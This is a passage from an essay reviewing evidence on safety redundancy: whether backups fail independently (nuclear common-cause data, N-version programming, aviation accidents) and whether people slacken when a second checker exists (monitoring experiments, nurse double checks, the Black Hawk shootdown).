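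Perrow's reply is hard to reconcile with his own example of the tanker Torrey Canyon, which he had let change position on his chart during a single voyage. Weick also argued, from a study of the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, that both complexity and coupling change with the situation. But allowing them to change over time makes the circularity problem worse unless someone measures the changes as they happen.

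### Three questions that evidence can answer

Nobody can observe whether accidents are inevitable, but the dispute about redundancy depends on three things that researchers can measure.

| Question | Result that would favour Perrow and Sagan | Result that would favour the Berkeley group |
|---|---|---|
| Do backups fail independently? | They fail together so often that the second adds little | They seldom fail together, at least when they work in different ways |
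| Do people slacken or take more risks when they know of a backup? | Errors or risks rise enough to cancel most of the benefit | Effort stays the same or improves among well-trained people |
| Does redundancy prevent more accidents than it causes? | Backups do net harm in complex, tightly coupled systems | Backups reduce total harm even in those systems |

To test whether backups fail independently, researchers need to know how often each fails alone and how often they fail together. Suppose two inspectors each miss one fault in 100. In 100,000 faults, both should miss about ten if they err independently, and about 100 if the second misses one in ten of the faults that the first misses. With only 1,000 faults, the expected numbers are 0.1 and 1, and researchers could not tell the two cases apart. Ordinary records are also misleading, because a fault that both inspectors miss may never be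 written down. Researchers should therefore plant known faults and keep the inspectors from seeing each other's verdicts. They could then vary what the inspectors share, such as drawings, instruments or training, to find out which of these makes them miss the same faults.

The best way to test whether people slacken when they have a backup is to introduce a second check at different times in different places. For example, 12 aircraft maintenance bases might each start with one inspector, and each month another base, chosen at random, would get a second. Researchers would compare the bases that had two inspectors with those still waiting, so that a change affecting all of them, such as a new type of aircraft, would not distort the result. They would plant faults and count those the first inspector missed, before the second corrected anything. Counting only reported errors would not work, because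 a second inspector finds more errors even if the work has improved, and Mascini's factory shows that people are lenient with close colleagues. At some bases, the second inspector could work unannounced for the first few months. If the first inspector became careless only after the announcement, knowing about the backup would be the likely cause.

Even if redundancy makes people less careful, whether it improves safety depends on how much less careful they become. If a lone inspector misses 10% of faults and each of two inspectors misses 15% because of the other's presence, Sagan is right that people slacken. But the pair misses only 2.25% of faults if their errors are independent. Under the same assumption, each would have to miss about 32% before the pair did worse than one inspector alone. To detect overcompensation, researchers would also need to record the risks that managers accept,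 such as how often they shorten a repair or fly an aircraft with a known defect. In this example, managers' decisions would have to more than quadruple the number of faults to cancel the benefit of the second inspector.

Whether redundancy prevents more accidents than it causes is the hardest question to answer, because serious accidents are rare. If one happens every 1,000 plant-years, 100 plants will have about two in 20 years. Halving the rate would leave one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would also have to study smaller incidents and record whether a backup stopped each one, started it or made it worse. They would need records from uneventful plants too. Simply comparing plants that have many backups with plants that have few could mislead in either direction, because regulators may demand more backups at the most dangerous plants, while the richest and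 best-run companies can afford more of them.

A decisive study would vary both the system and the people. Perrow expected the harm from redundancy to depend mainly on complexity and coupling, while the Berkeley group expected the benefit to depend on training and shared knowledge. Independent engineers could first rate each site's complexity and coupling from its plans. Researchers could then add the same kind of backup at simple and complex sites, with well-trained and poorly trained crews at each. Perrow would be right if the backup did net harm at the complex, tightly coupled sites however good the crew was, and the Berkeley group would be right if good crews turned that harm into a benefit. A benefit confined to the loosely coupled sites would support Leveson and colleagues.

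Even this study would have to weight incidents by how bad they could have become. In a simple count, a backup that stopped 100 minor faults would look like a success even if it also created one new way for a catastrophe to happen, as the armed bomber over Thule did.

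## Whether backups fail independently

Researchers have more data on whether backups fail independently than on any other part of the dispute. Nuclear engineers have collected records of shared failures going back to 1980, and computer scientists have tested whether separately written programs make the same mistakes. Almost all of this evidence concerns machines and software, so it applies more directly to the pumps Perrow discusses and the engines Sagan discusses than to the sailors the Berkeley group studied.

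### The beta-factor model

Engineers in many industries allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which divides each part's failures into two kinds. A share β comes from causes that strike every part at once, and the rest happen to each part separately. If each of two parts fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately:

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Suppose *p* is 0.01 and β is 0.1. A shared cause then disables the pair 0.001 of the time, and separate failures coincide 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. The total is 0.00108, about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the parts failed independently. A third part barely helps, because it reduces the chance of coinciding separate failures to less than one in a million but leaves the shared failures at 0.001. In this model, adding parts cannot bring the total below β*p*.

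That floor follows from a strong assumption. The model treats every shared cause as disabling the whole group, as the software company PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains. A real cause, such as a badly written maintenance procedure, may disable two pumps but not a third. More detailed models therefore estimate separately how often a shared cause disables two parts, three parts and so on.

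### What American nuclear plants have recorded

The most detailed measurements come from American nuclear plants. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), a study for the NRC, reports that when something fails in a pair of similar components, a shared cause disables both about 2% of the time. That figure is based on operating experience from 1997 to 2015, and the equivalent for 1991 to 2005 was 4%.

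A shared cause disables every component in about 0.5% of failures in groups of three and about 0.25% in groups of four. The beta-factor model therefore understates the safety of larger groups, because many causes that disable two components leave others working.

Estimates vary widely around the average. The estimate is 1.1% for a pair of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, and 15% for cooling-water screens clogged by extreme conditions outside the plant, presumably because neighbouring screens stand in the same water. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, found that failures with environmental causes were two to three times as likely as the average failure to affect more than one component. Failures from design mistakes were 40% to 80% more likely than average to do so, failures from inside a component, such as wear,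 were about half as likely, and failures that people caused were slightly less likely.

Even a 2% share matters a lot if the parts are reliable. The table applies the beta-factor formula to pairs of parts, with β set at 2%.

| Each part fails once in | Pair fails once in, if independent | Pair fails once in, if 2% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 uses | 100 | 86 |
| 100 uses | 10,000 | 3,400 |
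| 1,000 uses | 1 million | 48,000 |
| 10,000 uses | 100 million | 500,000 |

Sharing hardly changes the result for the least reliable parts. A pair of the most reliable parts fails 200 times as often as the simple calculation predicts, but is still 50 times as reliable as a single part.

Shared failures are a serious problem for the calculation that two parts, each failing once in 32,000 hours, meet the aviation regulators' billion-hour target. If 2% of their failures were shared, both would fail in the same hour about once in 1.6 million hours. Aircraft parts may share far fewer failures than nuclear pumps do, but if just one failure in 32,000 had a shared cause, both parts would fail together twice as often as if they failed independently.

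Perrow put nuclear plants among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, so a figure of 2% is more favorable to backups than his theory might suggest. But the figure leaves out some of the failures that worried him most. The NRC's database counts a shared failure only if the cause lies within the components or acts on them directly. If two pumps stop because equipment that supplies them has failed, analysts model that connection separately. They can do this only for connections they know about, and Perrow worried about the ones nobody had noticed. The database also treats each reactor separately, so it does not measure failures that affect several reactors at one site.

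Shared failures have become much rarer. American plants had about 33 a year from 1997 to 2001 and about three a year from 2017 to 2020, including cases in which the components were only degraded. Cases in which every component in the group failed completely fell from five a year to one every two years. Ma and Kvarfordt reviewed the events and found that better maintenance was most often the relevant defence, with closer monitoring and more varied equipment also ranking near the top. This fits the Berkeley group's view that organisations can learn to keep their backups working, although the plants may just have had fewer failures of every kind.

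The improvement also makes the remaining risk harder to measure. From 2006 to 2020, motor-driven pumps had about 340 independent failures to start and only four events that involved a shared cause. For some rarer equipment, plants recorded no shared-cause failures, so the published estimate comes almost entirely from the average for other components. Ma and colleagues expect this problem to grow as each new estimate draws on fewer events.

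### Separately written programs

An identical spare gives no protection against a design mistake, because it has the same mistake. Two copies of a program will give the same wrong answer to the same input, even if the computers work perfectly. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system accepts the answer that most versions give. This applies von Neumann's majority vote to software. The reliability it promised depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

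Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they usually would not. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let θ stand for the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all possible programmers whose programs would get it wrong. Two programs chosen at random both get that input wrong with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is:

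(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so the programs fail independently only in that case.

For example, suppose 10% of inputs are hard, each program gets 10% of the hard ones wrong, and no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of inputs, which is ten times the 0.01% that independence would imply. This happens even if the programmers never spoke to each other or used the same textbook, because when one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 1% to 10%.

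The same formula shows that voting can make matters worse on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, the majority of three programs gets it wrong 65% of the time, and adding more programs raises the figure towards 100%. Extra versions help with mistakes that a minority of programmers make. In 1987 Hughes published a similar model of redundant hardware, with the operating environment in place of the input. If two similar machines are both more likely to fail in some conditions than in others, they will fail together more often than independence predicts. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, generalised Hughes's model and showed that machines need not fail together this often if designers deliberately make them different.

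John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later criticised both schools of accident research, tested the assumption that backups fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the same program without discussing it. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of another program that had already passed several million.

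Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. On two of those tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults the experimenters found affected two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points on a line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees, and other students forgot one of these cases. Students at both universities made these mistakes and named similar parts of the problem as the most difficult. We would expect this if the difficulty came from the problem, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory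 assumes.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They thought the students who took part in it had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed from six programs before acceptance.

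In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, as some of theirs did. Another experiment, led by NASA, ran 921,000 tests on 20 programs using a method closely related to the Los Angeles one, and also found that the programs did not fail independently.

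The reply is convincing on independence, but the original experiment has limits. It used one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other applications. They also never claimed that extra versions are useless, and in their experiment the extra versions helped. A single program failed on about 0.07% of tests, while a majority vote among three failed on about 0.004%, so voting made failure about 17 times rarer. It would have made failure more than 600 times rarer if the programs had failed independently. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, a thirtyfold improvement.

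N-version programming remained rare because each extra version cost about as much to write as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest has revived now that language models can write programs cheaply, although versions from similar models may share mistakes, as the students' versions did.

### Shared design, surroundings and location

Backups that look separate can share the same flaw. In June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 went off course 39 seconds into its first flight and broke apart with four satellites on board. It carried two guidance computers running identical software. According to Downer, the software produced a number too large for the system to handle, and both computers shut down within milliseconds of each other. The spare would have saved the rocket if one computer's hardware had failed, but the fault was in the software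 both computers ran.

In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 within minutes of each other at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean. Engineers had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that airlines taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided down out of the ash cloud, and the crew landed safely at Jakarta. Using four different engine designs would probably not have helped, because every jet engine takes in the surrounding air.

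The backups on a United Airlines DC-10 failed together because they shared a location. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, each with its own pumps, fluid and power sources. In July 1989 its tail engine exploded, and fragments cut all three systems. The manufacturer had designed the aircraft to resist such fragments, and the industry had considered losing all three systems impossible. The crew regained some control by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and some of the passengers survived. Nobody had designed the engines as a backup for the controls, but they worked differently from the hydraulics, so the fragments did not disable them.

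In the terms of Yellman's *Redundancy Killers* (1998), the DC-10's failure was a cascade and the ash cloud was a common external cause. Distance or shielding can stop a cascade, but placing engines far apart on an aircraft doesn't protect them from ash, because they all fly through the same air. Ariane 5 fits neither description well, since the cause was already inside both computers before the launch.

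People can also cause physically separate parts to fail together. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which several engines failed in flight because the same maintenance staff had checked all three and left out the seals that stop oil from leaking. An analysis of the engines alone would have missed this shared cause, because it lay in how they were maintained. The case supports Sagan's point that organisations create shared causes of failure, but organisations can also remove them, for instance by having different mechanics work on each engine.

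### Deliberately different methods

If similar backups share weaknesses, designers can try to make them different. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to teams that use different methods to write their programs. The chance that two such programs both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two methods' difficulties, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

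To see how much this might matter, suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10% of inputs are hard for each method and that its programs get 10% of those wrong.

| Share of one method's hard inputs that are also hard for the other | Chance that both programs fail |
|---|---|
| All | 0.001 |
| Half | 0.0005 |
| One in ten | 0.0001, as if independent |
| None | 0 |

Littlewood and Miller showed that two programs could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but this does not show that any real pair does. According to Downer, experiments have found that different designs are safer together than identical ones but less safe than independent ones would be. Designers who trained in the same profession and received the same specification tend to reach similar solutions. They also tend to agree about which conditions are normal, so even very different designs may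 fail in the same unusual conditions.

Backups can differ more if they use different information as well as different designs. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. American naval navigators compare a satellite position with the bearings of landmarks. The carriers' overlapping backups for directing fighters work the same way. Such backups are still not fully independent. Extreme temperatures, for example, often come with extreme pressure or moisture, so the same weather can cause errors in two different instruments.

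Knight and Leveson concluded that designers should not rely on chance to make backups different. Hardware engineers already search for any cause that could disable several parts, then change the design to remove it, and Knight and Leveson thought software engineers might need similar techniques. This is more demanding than hiring a second team, because someone must list what the teams will share, such as a specification, a set of tests or a source of data, and decide which of these to separate.

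Nobody can prove by testing alone that backups are independent enough for the most demanding uses, however different the backups are. Butler and Finelli make this argument about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Showing that a pair fails together no more than once in a billion hours would take more than a billion hours of testing. Multiplying the two failure rates was supposed to avoid this problem. Nuclear engineers face a similar difficulty as they replace older controls with digital ones. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the beta-factor model to software in these systems, for which there are few records of shared failures. The resulting estimates depend heavily on engineers' judgement about what the programs have in common.

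### How much protection remains

Backups can be well worth having even if they sometimes fail together. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) found that redundant parts rarely fail independently, but that adding one generally still makes the system less likely to fail. They therefore thought managers should ask whether the improvement justifies the cost. Using identical parts saves the most on design, but a mistake in the design can disable them all.

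They developed this approach for NASA's decision to send two identical rovers to Mars in 2003. NASA had used pairs of spacecraft before, in the Viking and Voyager missions. Suppose a spacecraft has a 30% chance of failure, and a third of that risk comes from causes that would also disable its twin. The chance of losing both is 0.10 + 0.20² = 14%. That is higher than the 9% chance if failures were independent, but still less than half the risk of sending only one. Because a single spacecraft is so likely to fail, adding a second keeps most of its benefit even when the two share many causes of failure.

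Airliner engines are at the other extreme, since they fail so rarely that even a small proportion of shared failures could greatly increase the chance of losing both. Twin-engined aircraft now fly most long ocean routes, where the nearest airport may be hours away. Suppose each engine fails once in 100,000 flying hours, and an aircraft that loses one needs three hours to reach an airport. If the engines failed independently, an aircraft would lose both about once in 1.7 billion flying hours. If 2% of engine failures were shared, as in the average nuclear pair, it would lose both about once in five million hours, or about twice a year in a fleet that flew ten million hours annually.

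The spread of twin-engined aircraft is indirect evidence that engine failures are much less likely to be shared than failures in nuclear plants, because airlines would hardly have come to depend on these aircraft if they lost both engines that often. A direct test would compare how often one engine stopped with how often both did over the same flying hours. Airlines also work to keep the engines independent. Downer mentions that they must build redundancy into some of their maintenance before they can fly twin-engined aircraft in this way.

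An aircraft's engines can fail together because they depend on the same fuel. In August 2001, a fuel leak near the right engine of an Airbus A330 flying from Toronto to Lisbon emptied the plane's tanks over the Atlantic, and both engines stopped. A third engine drawing on the same fuel would have stopped too. The crew glided the plane to the Azores and landed.

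## Whether people slacken or take more risks when they know of a backup

People might try less hard when they know someone else has the same task. Engines don't react to a backup in this way, though they can share a weakness, such as a common fuel tank. To judge how much slackening matters, researchers need to measure separately whether each person tries less and whether the pair still catches more problems than one person would alone.

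If a lone checker catches a share *p* of faults, two checkers whose errors are independent will together catch more than *p* as long as each catches more than 1 − √(1 − *p*). The table shows how far each checker's performance can fall before the second checker adds nothing.

| Lone checker catches | Each partner must catch more than | Fall that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
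| 80% | 55% | 31% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

Slackening is therefore most likely to cancel the benefit of adding a second person when one person could already do the job almost perfectly. When faults are hard to find, people would have to become very careless before a pair did worse than one person working alone.

### Two people watching at the same time

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated control room in a chemical plant. They had to order chemicals, change the coolant and check each of an automatic controller's 144 decisions by opening two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner behind a partition was checking the same decisions and that only the pair's joint result would count.

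On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions, and people with a partner fully checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Partial eta-squared, which here measures how much of the variation in scores is explained by whether people worked alone or with a partner, was 0.13, which researchers usually call a medium effect. The gap widened over the 48-minute task, as lone workers checked slightly more and those with partners slightly less. The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated they said they were.

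On average, the two members of a pair together checked 125 different decisions. If both had kept up the lone worker's rate and chosen independently which decisions to check, they would have checked about 137. By slackening, the pairs thus lost about half of the improvement they might have made. The remaining difference between pairs and lone workers was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that the second person had not improved reliability. That conclusion goes too far, because such a small experiment could easily miss a moderate improvement. The controller also never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked but not how many failures they caught.

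Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two later experiments in which the automation did fail. People who had a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than lone workers. By the formula above, a 25% fall cancels the benefit of a second person only if a lone worker finds at least 89% of failures, or if the partners tend to miss the same failures. The result shows that social loafing can make a second person useless, as Sagan warned, but on a harder task a pair with the same fall would still find considerably more failures than a lone worker.

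Another group in the same experiments expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They each checked about as carefully as people working alone, and each pair found more failures than a lone worker did. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had similarly reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013) that expecting individual feedback reduced social loafing.

Other experiments measured only the pair's joint performance. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone on a task in which an automated aid sometimes missed a problem or gave bad advice. Crews were as likely as individuals to overlook the missed problems and to follow the bad advice. Training about such mistakes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but no less likely to overlook missed problems. Cymek and colleagues point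 out that nobody recorded how often each crew member checked the aid, so social loafing is only one possible explanation. Both members may have looked carefully and trusted the same faulty aid, which would be a common-cause failure.

### One person checking after another

Many workplaces have a second person repeat a check that someone else has finished. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied this with a routine error-checking task. According to Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, the second person spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it. This did not happen when the first checker was less reliable.

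Trusting a reliable colleague is sensible most of the time, because the colleague leaves little to find. It becomes dangerous when that colleague misses more than usual, because the second person may have stopped looking by then. Seeing a partner's mistakes seems to protect against this. In a simulated search for flaws in copper components, which Cymek also describes, Bertovic told some second inspectors that their partner was highly experienced. They found as many flaws as inspectors who were not told this, perhaps because they could see that the partner had found only 66% of them.

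Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested whether it matters if the second checker can see the first checker's results. Their participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Neither checker slackened when the second could not see the first's results. Second checkers who saw the results of a highly reliable partner checked much less and did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks. In both cases, the pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone.

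In the 2024 experiments, Cymek removed the competing tasks and made the search resemble breast cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for 36 letter Es among 92 similar-looking Fs, using the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time. Coloured frames warned them when they were taking too long. Each experiment had three groups of about 20 people, who worked alone, as first inspectors or as second inspectors. The partners were not really connected, and Cymek scored each pair by combining a first inspector's results with a second inspector's.

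The table shows average results. For the version with visible marks, it includes only targets in the last quarter of the images, where the second inspectors saw no marks.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: targets found, out of nine | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Visible marks: targets found, out of nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Visible marks: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
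| Visible marks: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

In the blind version, which had 60 participants, nobody seemed to slacken. Pairs found 71% of the targets, and people working alone found 40%. If the first and second inspectors had missed targets independently, pairs would have found about 73%, so their misses overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. The experiment was large enough to detect big differences between the groups but could have missed a small loss of effort.

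In the version with visible marks, which had 57 participants, the second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than the first inspectors. But they did not spend significantly less time than people working alone, so by the usual definition this was not social loafing. The first inspectors may have widened the gap by trying harder because they knew someone would see their work. They spent 17% longer than people working alone, although this difference was just short of statistically significant.

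The pair's score in that version is less informative because no second inspector saw a real partner's marks. Cymek showed them marks from an invented partner who found every target in the first three quarters of the images and missed all nine in the last quarter. Real first inspectors found fewer than half the targets, and a second inspector who noticed a real partner's misses might have searched harder.

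Cymek reports that some studies of real breast screening found slightly more cancers when two radiologists read each image, some found no difference, and one found that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. None of the studies measured effort, so the disappointing results do not show that radiologists slackened.

### Machines as partners

People can also slacken when their backup is a machine. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a study in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events that required a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always accurate.

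Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.2 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice about four times out of six. Yet they responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid, because the aid helped them with the other 88. A backup can make people much less watchful and still improve the overall result. Whether the aid is worthwhile depends on how serious the newly missed events are, and this count gives all 100 events equal weight.

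Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, found a similar loss of watchfulness in factory-style inspection. Volunteers searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports that those who worked after the robot found fewer defects during about 90 minutes of work. Onnasch expected motivation to fall further in longer, routine shifts with little feedback.

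### Medication double checks

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. Tamuz and Harrison (2006) examined this practice using normal accident theory and high reliability theory, and found reasons for caution in both. Normal accident theory suggests that when two nurses share a check, neither may feel responsible for finding mistakes, while high reliability theory suggests that a routine check can make nurses less alert to risk. The two theories agree more here than in the general debate about redundancy.

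Researchers have measured a modest benefit from double checks. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (2018) cites an older comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. At that rate, a hospital would need about 1,160 extra checks to prevent one error. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically. But it suggests that double checks prevented over a quarter of the errors, so the value of double-checking depends partly on how harmful those errors would have been.

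Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors or harm. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three of the studies they reviewed were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double checks, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (2025) cites the same review as showing that double-checking is not effective, a stronger conclusion than so few studies can support.

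Staff may skip a required check, or record one they did not do. In the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, observers saw nurses do the required checks for from about half to almost all doses, depending on the study. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed each of the other items.

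The check is also less useful when it is primed, meaning that the first nurse gives the answer, for example by holding up a syringe and saying that it contains five millilitres. The second nurse then only has to agree, whereas in an independent check the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. Priming is like showing Cymek's second inspectors the first inspector's marks, except that a second nurse who disagrees also has to contradict a colleague face to face. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation.

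Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on children's wards. Where hospital policy required a double check, nurses nearly always did a primed one, and these checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses did a double check that the policy did not require. Nurses may take more care over a check they have chosen to do, but the circumstances may also differ in other ways, such as the ward being quiet. Independent checks were too rare for the study to show how well they worked.

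Nurses may skip checks or do them badly for reasons other than social loafing. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why this happens and how hospitals have tried to improve checking. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available. Some nurses deliberately skipped checks they considered unnecessary. A nurse with no colleague available is not relying on one, and telling that nurse to take more responsibility would not help. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues recommend changing staffing and workflow, and requiring checks only in higher-risk situations.

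*Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), a survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs were more likely to report frequent errors. The paper takes this as a sign that selective checks detect more errors. That is possible, but these units might also have made more errors.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

The second fighter pilot's visual check was only one of several safeguards that failed in the 1994 shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, which killed all 26 people on board. The others included the fighters' electronic system for identifying aircraft and monitoring by controllers in an AWACS radar aircraft.

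The electronic check failed because the helicopters were using the wrong identification code for the area. One AWACS controller handled aircraft heading into the no-fly zone and another handled those inside it. The helicopters stayed on the first controller's radio frequency after entering the zone, while the fighters were talking to the second. The fighter pilots reported their radar contacts, but nobody on the AWACS warned them that the aircraft might be friendly.

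The leading pilot flew past and misidentified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. He announced this over the radio before the second pilot had spoken. The second pilot had therefore already been told what to expect when he made his own check and gave the ambiguous reply that Carroll discusses. He might have been more likely to admit his doubts if he had been required to identify the helicopters before hearing his leader's answer.

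The organisational researcher Scott Snook argued in *Friendly Fire* (2000) that the AWACS crew did nothing partly because so many people could have intervened that nobody felt personally obliged to. This is close to what Sagan feared, but the accident cannot show that fewer controllers would have done better. A single controller could not have left the helicopters to a colleague, but would also have had more aircraft to watch. Some of the failures, such as the wrong code, had nothing to do with anyone making less effort.

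Military crews can also back one another up successfully. Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, studied the two-person crews of Apache attack helicopters in a European air force, using interviews, mission recordings and observation. The pilots extensively took over from each other and corrected each other. But Bakx warned against relying on this blindly, because pilots with similar training who share a small cockpit may find it hard to give each other a fresh view. If both make the same mistaken assumption, one can take over from the other without correcting it.

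### Safety caps and seat belts

Experiments on checking measure effort, so most of the evidence on overcompensation comes from consumer safety. The economist W. Kip Viscusi (1984) studied an example that Sagan also used, the child-resistant caps that American regulators had required on aspirin since 1972. Viscusi found no clear reduction in aspirin poisonings beyond the existing trend, and an increase in poisonings from other painkillers that the rule did not cover. He suggested that the caps had lulled parents into storing medicines less carefully.

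Some parents also left the caps off because they were hard to open. This would weaken the safeguard without any overcompensation, since these parents were avoiding a nuisance and did not necessarily believe the cap made the bottle safe. This is similar to the propped-open door in Norman's argument.

Later research on deaths was more favourable to the caps. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging for prescription medicines had prevented about 460 deaths of young children between 1974 and 1992. In 2002 he estimated that it had reduced child deaths from aspirin by about a third. Rodgers worked for the agency that ran the programme, and his estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without it. His estimates and Viscusi's results can both be right, because a cap may slow a child down enough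 to prevent a fatal dose without preventing every poisoning. If Rodgers is right, any carelessness that the caps encouraged cancelled only part of their benefit.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) looked for the same effect among drivers. If wearing a seat belt made people drive more dangerously, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died as belt use rose, since belts don't protect them. They found no significant sign of this in data on belt use across the United States. Belts reduced deaths overall, although by less than the government had estimated.

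These findings count against the idea that people usually respond to a safeguard by taking enough extra risk to cancel it. They are weaker evidence about organisations. Drivers who take more risk may be hurt themselves, but the managers who approved the Challenger launch were not on board. Managers may also be under pressure to use a safety margin to increase output, and drivers with new seat belts seldom face that pressure.

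### Conditions that preserve effort

Individual feedback has the clearest experimental support. In the control-room experiments, a second person became useful again when participants expected feedback on their own performance. Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in flight simulations and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

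Blind checking also helps, because a second person who cannot see the first answer has to work out their own. It helped participants keep up their effort when they were busy with other tasks, which is when seeing the first person's answers did the most harm. With no competing work, pairs did about equally well whether or not those answers were visible, so blinding may matter most for busy staff. Cymek describes a study of Dutch breast screening in which blind double reading found marginally more cancers than non-blind reading but produced slightly more false alarms.

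The evidence for naming each person's duties comes more from accidents and fieldwork than from experiments. Zhao and colleagues warn that nurses may pay less attention when it is unclear who is responsible for what, and the AWACS crew's inaction is consistent with this. A hospital could combine named duties with blind checking by asking each nurse to calculate the dose separately and record the result before comparing answers. This much separation may not always be necessary, since aircraft carrier crews listen openly to one another's arresting-gear settings, but those crews practise together constantly.

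Hospitals have got nurses to do double checks more often by combining training with reminders, giving continuing feedback and using barcode systems to audit the checks. Zhao and colleagues caution that the evaluations are few and inconsistent, and that records often show that a second check took place but not whether it was independent.

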